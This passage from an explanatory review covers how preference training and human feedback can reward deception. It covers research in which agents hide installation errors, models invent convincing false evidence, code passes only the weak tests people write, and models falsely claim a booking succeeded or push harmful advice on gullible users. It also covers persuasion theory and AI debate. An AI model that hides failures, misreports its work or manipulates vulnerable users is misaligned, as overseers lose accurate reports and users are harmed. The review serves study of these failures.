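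Irrelevant traits also correlate with winning in ordinary preference data, but much more weakly than in Hahm and colleagues' experiments. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train popular reward models. When only one response used a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time, or about 1.9 times for every loss. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, or 1.2 wins for every loss. In Hahm and colleagues' main dataset, a response with the trait won about 340 times for every loss to one without it. Even in their test with a slight difference in quality, it won 34 times for every loss. Part of this difference arises because Hahm and colleagues used the best and worst of four responses, but we can still learn little from their experiments about correlations as weak as those that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

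Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to exaggerate one trait at a time in otherwise similar responses, then compared reward models' choices with people's. Across five traits, exaggeration had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. After further training on examples in which the exaggerated response lost, the reward models disagreed with people less often, but the rate fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

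Much stronger correlations arise by accident when only two models write all the responses. Some developers save the cost of a judge by treating a larger model's response as the winner and a smaller model's as the loser. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that a trait then predicts the winner with accuracy

1/2 + 1/2 × |p − q|

where p and q are the rates at which the two models show the trait. If the larger model uses headings in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, headings alone identify the winner 80% of the time.

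Curci and colleagues trained a classifier to tell winning answers to mathematics problems from losing ones using only their formatting. Its AUROC was 0.83 for one pair of models and 1.00, or perfect separation, for another. A small model improved by 4.8 percentage points on average across four benchmarks when it was trained on judged responses from many models, but got slightly worse when it was trained on responses from single pairs of models without a judge. Using nine models to write the responses, still without a judge, gave better average results than single pairs for three of the four models tested.

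Mixing in responses from other models should also reduce the influence that a model in training has over its own preference data, although Curci and colleagues did not test this. If Lambert is right that a model learns more reliably from comparisons of its own responses, mixing would make its learning less reliable.

An irrelevant trait has already spread through a deployed system for a related reason. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, this reward gave higher scores to responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins than to other responses to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin".

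This differs from Hahm and colleagues' experiment, because the reward favoured the words and OpenAI doesn't report that they came with better answers. But the model's own writing helped spread them. Mentions of goblins also increased in responses without the Nerdy personality, and OpenAI found many such mentions in the data it used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. The company believes rewarded responses had been reused as training examples, which made the habit stronger. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause.

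## Models that influence what evaluators see and believe

Annotators who compare two short answers can read everything they judge. But when an AI agent installs software or searches the web, evaluators don't see much of its work, and a written answer may depend on documents that nobody has time to check. Evaluators then rate what they believe happened, so training favours anything that makes them believe the work went better.

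### True value and apparent value

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when evaluators see only part of what a model does. An agent passes through a sequence of states, which has a true value, G, to the evaluator. She sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about which sequence produced them. The sequence's apparent value, G_obs, is the average of G under that belief. When she compares two sequences, the probability that she prefers one follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent values in place of true ones.

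A developer who assumes that she saw everything will learn the apparent value, G_obs, and mistake it for the true value, G. If a given state always produces the same observation, RLHF with unlimited comparisons therefore favours the policy with the highest average apparent value. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem.

The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the true value exceeds the apparent value, or zero. Lang and colleagues average both errors over everything a policy does and use them to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a reference policy:

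- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower underestimation error and a lower true value.

Overjustification is a failure even though it leaves the human better informed, because it takes time from more useful work. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the adviser learns more about it, but the two have no time left to plan.

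Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that is best by apparent value but not by true value must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, when compared with a policy that is best by true value but not by apparent value. Apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The first policy, which RLHF favours, has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so this difference must be larger for it. It must therefore have more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which is overjustification, or both. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

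### A hidden error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or go on to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. A successful installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failure doesn't show in the log. A hidden failure loses the human one extra point.

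If the log doesn't mention CUDA, she can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or stopped after the driver. Suppose she thinks these are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth −5, so she values the log at −2. A failure she can see is worth −4. By hiding a failure, the agent raises her estimate by 2 points, although the outcome is 1 point worse than a visible failure.

The table shows the average values for two cases. In the first, the installation works half the time and her suspicion of a hidden failure is 50%. In the second, it works one time in ten and her suspicion is 90%.

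| What the agent does after installing the driver | True value, first case | Apparent value, first case | True value, second case | Apparent value, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, honest logging is best, but RLHF favours hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation with an average overestimation error of 1.5 points. RLHF would favour honest logging only if the evaluator's suspicion of a silent log were above five sixths. The agent benefits because a silent log can have an innocent explanation, just as a seller with bad news benefits when buyers know that some sellers have no evidence.

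However, more suspicion isn't always better. In the second case, the agent should stop because the installation will probably fail. But a suspicious human values the silent log at −4.4, so RLHF favours trying the installation openly, even though this visibly fails nine times out of ten. This is an example of overjustification, because the attempt serves mainly to show that the agent isn't hiding a failure.

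Apparent and true value would match if the evaluator knew exactly which policy had produced the log and reasoned perfectly about it. For example, if she knew that the policy always tries the installation and hides errors, she would know that a silent log means the installation failed. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, and it is especially hard to satisfy during training, when the policy keeps changing.

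### What modelling the evaluator can repair

A developer could model what the human believes after each possible observation, instead of assuming that she saw everything, and use that model to infer her true values from her comparisons. Lang and colleagues ask how much of her values this method could recover if the model of her beliefs were exactly right and she made unlimited comparisons.

The matrix Γ turns rewards for individual states into values for whole sequences, and the matrix B turns those values into the apparent values of observations. The evaluator's comparisons determine G, the values of sequences, up to a constant and up to any change that Γ can produce and B turns into zero. Lang and colleagues call this set of changes the ambiguity. Such a change leaves the apparent value of every observation the same, so no comparison can reveal it.

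The CUDA example has an ambiguity of this kind. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so a learner can infer from the evaluator's feedback only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Both are worth 11. If she thinks they are equally likely, the learner could instead conclude that success is worth 1 with error logging and 21 with errors suppressed, because the average is the same. An agent optimised for those values would hide errors, even though the developer had modelled her beliefs perfectly.

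Lang and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated cases. Two were in the table, and the other two involved an installation that leaves no trace when it succeeds, unless the agent prints a long log that the human would rather not see. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four cases. A learner that knew the human's beliefs chose the right one in three, failing only in the first case in the table, where the ambiguity remained. The theory also predicted ambiguity in the table's second case, and they attributed the learner's success there to luck.

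Small mistakes in the model of an evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values, provided there is no ambiguity about those values. But a developer would still need to know what each evaluator believes after seeing each log, and people don't form beliefs about every state of a complicated computer system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about. Developers could also pay for some evaluations with full access to the agent's work, or let evaluators ask the agent what happened, which would require reliable answers from it.

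### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people with limited time. It used two small models, now several generations old: Llama-2-7B to answer questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B to write programs.

In the question task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers through the freelance site Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The readers could consult the passage, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could run it and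 write their own tests.

The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. The researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the programming model for programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

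People approved of the trained models' outputs more often, although the models were barely more accurate. The table's false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | People's error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
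|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, people did worse than they would have by guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain the results. Readers used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

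The original and trained question-answering models both invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more believable, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tended to write. In one case, its incorrect program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its mistake was easy to find.

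Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Their probe did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model, although a similar one had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

In a later critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much these experiments reveal about ordinary RLHF. They examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. The reward models scored arguments without access to the passage, so they couldn't check the arguments against it. The model being trained received only the start of the passage, which in more than 85% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore learn to sound convincing, but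 it usually couldn't work out the correct answer.

The critics repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it and the reward model the whole passage, and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages short again but kept the other changes, the model did little better than guessing, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people. Wen and colleagues replied that they had meant the reward models to be flawed, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that cutting long inputs short is common.

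The critique does not undermine the finding that the trained models' wrong outputs fooled people more often, but it casts doubt on whether ordinary training would produce such outputs. The question-answering results come from a pipeline in which neither the model nor the reward model has the evidence, whereas in Lang and colleagues' theory the agent sees everything and could act honestly. The programming result is stronger evidence, since only about a third of the problem descriptions were truncated. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the flaws explained most of that effect, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

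### Targeting the users who are easiest to influence

A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal much more about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how a model uses that information. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from users simulated by other language models.

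| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs or stealing | Encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a ticket with a tool that fails | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, talk the user out of the trip, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
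| Advice about trying something harmful for the first time | Conversations in which they went ahead and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The booking task closely resembles the CUDA example because the user can't see that the tool has failed. Before training, the model almost never behaved harmfully except when advising on risky actions, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

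At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, only a minority did. The prompts described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even if the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something in the prompt distinguished the groups. The other 98% rewarded appropriate answers, but this did little to protect the vulnerable users because their prompts looked different.

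Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix public safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when the safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on tests for sycophancy and toxicity. A developer who relied on those tests would have thought the model had become safer.

The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge each conversation and remove harmful ones from the training data. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and a version that used the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering could stop the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking,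 which the judge was much worse at spotting. For example, the model raised doubts about the weather at the user's destination.

In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. Any filter with a fixed threshold has this problem, because training can favour whatever earns the most votes among the conversations that pass.

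Standard tests often missed the change in behaviour. Sycophancy and toxicity scores barely moved in many cases, and were no different from the original model's when only 2% of users were vulnerable. These tests average scores over general prompts, which rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour. Checking conversations from the training data worked better than these tests when the harm was obvious.

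The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. But simulated users may be easier to persuade than real ones, and Williams and colleagues call the setup for risky advice unrealistic. They argue that their results would matter even if only a small minority of users were vulnerable. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update is evidence of a general rise in sycophancy, but much weaker evidence about whether a model would single out particular people.

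### When a helpful assistant hides information

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant with exactly the same goals as the human may have good reason to break a rule against reducing what people see.

In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows her preferences. Each may see things the other can't. An assistant's action is observation interference if another available action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but left the human better informed. One observation is more informative than another if she could produce the second from the first without knowing anything else about the world. For example, a full list is more informative than the same list with random lines missing, because she could delete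 random lines herself.

An assistant often reveals more when it shares the human's reward. Suppose it has to install CUDA on a machine with logging turned off, and the installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, she does best to do nothing. With a log, she runs the experiment only if the installation succeeded, and averages half a point. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, because it shares the benefit of her better decision. RLHF in Lang and colleagues' first case instead rewarded an agent for hiding errors, because the agent's reward depended on the human's opinion of its work.

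An assistant may still need to interfere to pass on something that only it knows. Suppose the human asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones work with her other software. If it can't send her a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. She can then take the shortened list at face value, and any version she picks will work.

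Emmons and colleagues show that this reason no longer applies if the assistant can send her unlimited messages, since it can show the full list and tell her what to choose. That result assumes that messages take no time or effort and that she understands them. In practice, reading takes time, so a short list may still be better than a long one with an explanation.

The reason to interfere also disappears if we look at the assistant's whole policy instead of one action. If she knows the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she learns something from the short list that she wouldn't learn from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove there is always a best pair of policies, one for each player, in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere.

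But such a pair may require strange behaviour from the human, which creates another incentive for the assistant to alter what she sees. Suppose she is choosing between two computers, and the assistant will later choose one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer uses graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only a little about the brand. If both computers use ordinary processors, her choice reveals nothing about her stronger preference. The assistant can learn it by making one appear to use graphics processors and watching what she picks. To avoid this, she and the assistant could agree on a code in which choosing the first computer means "I prefer graphics processors", but then she might have to take the computer she likes less. If both sides can send messages, the problem goes away because she can state her preference.

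Human error provides the remaining incentive. Suppose one of two command settings is better by either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact difference, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, leaving an expected difference of 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when two options seem close in value, following the same logistic formula as Bradley-Terry. With the manual, a user picks the better setting 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average of about 3.86 points. With the summary, she picks it 98% of the time and averages about 3.93. The assistant should therefore give her the summary, even though neither of them has private information that a message could convey. Looking at the whole policy doesn't remove this incentive.

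Hiding information can also lead to worse choices. In one simulation, a human chose among five products after an assistant had the chance to hide some of them, and each knew different facts about the products. When her choices were almost random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which made the choice for her. As she became more reliable, hiding too many products wasted what she knew. The assistant had reason to hide more products when it had more private observations, and when it had none, hiding products only did harm. The simulation used a formula for human choice, so it can't show how much hiding products would help real people.

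A human who knows the assistant's policy can keep her beliefs calibrated, meaning that events she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time. She can do this even if the assistant interferes, and even if its policy changes, as long as she knows the rule by which it changes. The interference leaves her less certain than she could have been, but not systematically wrong. Calibration won't protect her from an assistant whose goals differ from hers, just as it didn't protect the judge in the courtroom example from a prosecutor with other aims.

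Removing lines from a computer's output can therefore help or harm the human. In one example it leads them to a working version of CUDA, and in the other it conceals a failed installation, so the action alone doesn't show whether it is harmful. A ban on withholding information would rule out useful summaries and filters, but allowing it relies on the assistant already having the right goals, which preference learning is supposed to provide. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override it. For example, the list of versions could come with a note that incompatible ones are hidden and a button to show them. Evaluators whose ratings train the model have more reason to see the full record, because whatever the model hides from them can also distort the reward it learns.

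## Competing sources of evidence, including AI debate

A developer who suspects one source of hiding evidence can consult another with different interests. The second source can't force the first to reveal anything, but it can reveal evidence itself, and nobody can withdraw evidence the developer has already seen. Economists have used this asymmetry to work out when additional sources protect the person receiving the evidence.

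*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) models senders who each choose any test at no cost, see the result privately, and send the receiver a message about it that she can verify. She also knows which tests they ran. The key condition is that each sender can bring about any outcome more informative than the one the others would produce without him. This requires him to tailor his test to theirs, for example by retesting only the cases that a rival's test flagged. An outcome is then unstable if any sender would gain from the receiver knowing more. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that, under this condition, adding senders or making their interests less aligned cannot make the set of equilibrium outcomes less informative.

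### A defence lawyer joins the prosecutor

In the courtroom example, the prosecutor's best investigation gets 60 of 100 defendants convicted, 30 of them innocent. Suppose a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also order tests. Acting alone, the lawyer would order none, because a judge who learns nothing acquits everybody. But once the prosecutor has 60 incriminating results, the lawyer can order a test of those defendants that proves one of them guilty. The other 59 then include 29 guilty and 30 innocent defendants, so the probability of guilt falls just below one half and the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor can respond with a test that clears one innocent defendant. The remaining 58 are then evenly split, and the judge convicts them again.

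As long as the judge has any doubt about a defendant, one of the lawyers gains by reducing it. The only equilibrium is therefore full disclosure, in which the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants and nobody else, even though neither lawyer cares whether her verdicts are correct.

The lawyers may also both want to hide something. In Gentzkow and Kamenica's variant, the defendant is a terrorist who has confessed, and the judge must decide whether interrogators got the confession legally or through torture. Both lawyers would prefer to keep the answer hidden, because terrorist groups could use it to train their members. Let c measure how much the lawyers care about hiding it. If c is between 4 and 25, they can leave the judge uncertain, but her belief must end up at least 1/√c away from one half. With c at 16 and a prior of 0.3, she can end up with a belief of 0.25 or 0.75 and be wrong a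 quarter of the time. If the lawyers colluded, they would reveal nothing and she would be wrong 30% of the time, which is only slightly worse. Two data vendors could be in a similar position if they promote rival behaviours but both want to hide that their annotators copy answers from a chatbot.

In practice, rivals often can't tailor their tests to each other's results. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2022) studies senders who run independent tests, as when two lobbies commission separate reports, and assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss. If the receiver chooses from a finite list of actions, she typically learns everything that matters for her choice in every equilibrium. This is because a sender can produce evidence so strong that only proof from the other side would outweigh it, which lets him exploit any doubt his rival leaves. When the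 senders' interests are nearly opposed, the receiver typically learns nearly everything. Ravindran and Cui advise a decision-maker who can add one more expert to pick whoever disagrees most with the experts she already has.

Opposed senders may still hide facts that would not change the decision. If they have only a very limited range of tests, the result can reverse, and competition can leave the receiver with less information. A version of the result still holds if each sender has only one test but can repeat it as often as they like, as a vendor might by collecting more comparisons of the same two responses.

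Competition does not pressure senders to disclose if their payoffs are linear in the receiver's belief, but in that case even a single sender gains nothing by designing the evidence.

Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye (2021) found that two competing senders who revealed information in turn revealed more in total than one sender did.

### When a second source does not help

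Gentzkow and Kamenica's guarantee applies only to outcomes that can be ranked by how informative they are. When two outcomes reveal different facts and so can't be ranked, adding a second sender can make the receiver worse off. In their example, one fact matters to the receiver about a hundred times as much as another. The two senders have identical interests, and they gain only if she acts correctly on the important fact and stays unsure about the minor one. If each expects the other to reveal the minor fact, neither can gain by revealing the important one, so she may learn only the minor fact, whereas a single sender would have told her the important one.

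Competition can also fail when each sender knows something different. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (Teja, Ghalme and Gujar, 2026) considers rivals who each observe only part of the state, such as two sellers who each know only their own product's quality. Suppose each product is good with probability 0.3, independently of the other. A buyer chooses the product more likely to be good, as long as that probability is at least one half, and tosses a coin if the two are equally likely. If both sellers are honest, each makes a sale 25.5% of the time. One of them could instead copy the prosecutor and use a test that, after a pass, leaves the buyer believing the product is good with probability exactly one half. His product would pass 60% of the time, and he would make a sale whenever it passed and the honest rival's product was bad, which is 42% of the time.

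Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium here. The rival knows nothing about the other seller's product, so it cannot expose the lenient test. Data vendors who see only their own annotators' work have the same limitation. Teja and colleagues prove that the buyer can make honesty an equilibrium by committing to a suitable decision rule before the sellers choose their tests. In this example, she could commit to buying only a product she is certain is good, but this rule, like the designer's stricter threshold, would be hard to keep.

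### Senders that want the same thing

*Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) finds that even slight uncertainty about the senders' interests can give the receiver all the information she needs, provided she consults only one of them. The exception is when the senders are perfectly aligned with each other and so act almost as one.

In one of their examples, a policy is equally likely to be beneficial or harmful, and two experts know which it is. A biased expert wants the policy either way, while an unbiased one wants what the policymaker wants. The table shows how often the policymaker makes the right decision. The figures for when she hears both experts describe one possible equilibrium.

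| How the policymaker uses the experts | Each has a 10% chance of being unbiased | Both are certainly biased |
|---|---|---|
| Has access to only one | 55% | 50% |
| Hears both | 59.5% | 50% |
| Compares their reporting rules, then consults one | 100% | 50% |

Comparing the experts' rules works because the experts compete for the decision maker's attention. If one offers less than full information, the other can offer the same information plus a little more and be the one she consults. This is worth doing if the other expert's interests might turn out to match hers. When both experts are certainly biased, neither gains by replacing the other, because she would make the same decision anyway.

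AI judges or critics built from the same model have almost perfectly aligned interests. If the model tends to overrate confident answers, every copy is likely to do so, and none has an incentive to point it out. Agreement among the copies is also weaker evidence than it seems. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so the second and third judges add nothing. A developer could give one copy an opposing interest by rewarding it for finding faults, but it would still miss faults that the model cannot detect.

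AI systems that are individually biased can still be useful together if their biases offset one another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that a user who consults several misaligned AI systems can, under certain conditions, do about as well as with a perfectly aligned one. One condition is that her goals are close to a weighted combination of the systems' goals, with no negative weights. In their example, a doctor consults models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model's goals include good treatment for patients but also favour its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company has a model, the average of the models' goals favours all the drugs equally, so the sponsors' biases cancel out. They would not cancel out if the best treatment were no drug at all, because every model would be biased towards prescribing one.

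Collina and colleagues tested whether variations of one prompt could supply enough diversity. They had a language model rate films using each of 100 variations, and compared the results with people's average ratings. The best weighted average had 71% less squared error than the best single variation, but a simple average did worse than that variation. A panel that gives every judge an equal vote may therefore waste its diversity. Finding the right weights also required people's ratings, which are the evidence a developer may be trying to replace.

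In theory, competition between AI providers achieves this without anyone calculating the weights. But the theory assumes that the providers reach an equilibrium and that the user draws correct conclusions from what their systems tell her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions are demanding. Yachbes and Tardos, who studied a single misaligned sender, also caution that broad claims about equilibria with several senders are delicate.

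### An outside source the sender cannot see

A receiver can also protect herself by using a source that no interested party controls. Suppose the judge gets an independent tip about each defendant that is right 80% of the time, and the prosecutor doesn't know about it. His usual investigation still clears 40 of the 100 defendants, all of them innocent. For the 60 with incriminating results, the judge follows the tip and gets 48 verdicts right. Her overall accuracy rises from 70% to 88%.

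If the prosecutor finds out about the tips, he can redesign his investigation. Under his best design, his evidence leaves the judge 80% sure that one defendant in six is guilty, and she convicts those defendants regardless of the tip. It leaves her 20% sure that each of the others is guilty, and she convicts them only if the tip points to guilt. He gets about 43 convictions per 100 defendants, compared with 30 before he knew about the tips. She is right 80% of the time, the same as with the tips alone. Her outside source still protects her, but she again gains nothing from his evidence.

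*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) shows that a sender can learn to adapt in this way without ever seeing the outside source, at least when the receiver has two possible actions. In the paper's example, an online marketplace's customers also consult a review site, and the marketplace sees only whether they buy. The marketplace varies how strongly its own evidence favours a product and looks for points where the share of customers who buy jumps. From each jump, it can work out how often customers see a particular kind of review when the product is good and when it is bad.

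Over T rounds, the sender's total loss compared with knowing the outside source from the start grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average loss per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. The method assumes the outside source never changes, so a developer who checks suppliers against a hidden set of trusted comparisons has a reason to replace that set occasionally.

### Language models as senders

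These results assume that senders can work out what to reveal. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested how well one language model (the sender) can persuade another (the receiver). They took contested claims from four collections of human arguments, including the Reddit forum ChangeMyView and the website debate.org. The sender had either one message or three rounds of conversation to try to raise the receiver's support for a claim, measured on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support".

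The receiver was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model. To check that its reactions were plausible, the researchers recruited 45 people to assess 149 conversations in which DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, was the sender. Their assessments suggested that the direction and size of the receiver's changes in view were reasonable. The check did not cover other pairs of models.

Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to train a model with only three billion parameters, rewarding it for shifting the receiver's view. The table shows the average shift towards the sender's position on the seven-point scale.

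| Sender | One round | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.2-3B before training | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B after training | 0.03 | 0.38 |

The stronger models, all now several generations old, were more persuasive, especially when they could respond to the receiver. Training nearly doubled the small model's effect over three rounds, though it remained far less persuasive than the strongest models. It also became more persuasive with two receivers it had not trained against.

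The choice of receiver could matter more than the choice of sender. In a single round, DeepSeek-R1 shifted Mistral-7B by 1.48 points but Llama-3.1-8B by only 0.23. Even the untrained three-billion-parameter model shifted Mistral-7B by 1.21. A developer who uses a language model as a judge should therefore test how easily its judgments shift.

The experiment is weaker evidence that models choose what to reveal in the way the theory predicts. The claims were matters of opinion, so Cheng and You had no known truth to compare with what a sender left out. As a rough measure of changing disclosure, they measured how similar each sender's messages were to one another, and found that larger models varied theirs more as the conversation went on. In another model's classification of their tactics, the senders relied mostly on evidence, credibility and the impact of the issue. These findings are consistent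 with strategic disclosure, but a sender that was simply better at arguing could also produce them.

The same skill can be used constructively. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a small adviser model chooses what information to give a larger model to improve its answers.

### Debate as a source of training judgements

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or AI judge picks the winner. A developer can use the verdict as a preference label or reward the winning debater directly. The debaters have opposite interests in the verdict, even if they are copies of the same model. The proposal depends on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

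The results about opposed senders don't guarantee that AI debate will work. They assume that the receiver can verify the evidence and reason correctly about it, but debaters can make false claims or arguments too complicated for the judge to follow. Two copies of a model may also share a mistaken belief, in which case neither will correct it.

Experiments have generally found that debate makes judges more accurate than a single AI adviser does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Participants were about ten percentage points more accurate when two AI systems argued opposite sides than when they heard from only one. The benefit was larger for people with mainstream views than for sceptics.

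Whether debate helps a judge more than having no adviser depends on the task. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested judges on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 60% to 88% for human judges and from 48% to 76% for AI judges. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, also found that debate helped AI judges when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the debaters had no such extra information, debate had mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

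Training debaters to win need not make them more misleading. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that AI judges were more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a single adviser to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy. This fits the experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which a model trained to convince people, without an opponent, became better at getting them to accept wrong answers. But all these debate experiments used models much weaker than today's best, and an opponent that could expose a weak debater's errors might not catch a stronger debater's.

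*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that debaters can still choose which true evidence the judge sees, even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. Ravindran and Cui's result has a similar gap, since competition over a decision forces disclosure only of the facts that bear on it. If a developer trains a model on debate transcripts as well as verdicts, the debaters' choice of evidence can influence what the model learns about other subjects.

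## Collecting, auditing and filtering evidence

Rival sources still control what they submit, but a developer can take back some of that control by choosing the comparisons itself and recording what happens to each one.

### Random assignment and complete logs

Suppose a developer draws the prompts and pairs of responses, assigns them to annotators at random, and runs the labelling page on its own servers. It logs every assignment before the annotator sees it, then adds the answer, refusal or timeout. The developer sets the probability that a given annotator gets a given pair, and no record can disappear because unanswered assignments stay in the log, so only the annotator's report is uncertain.

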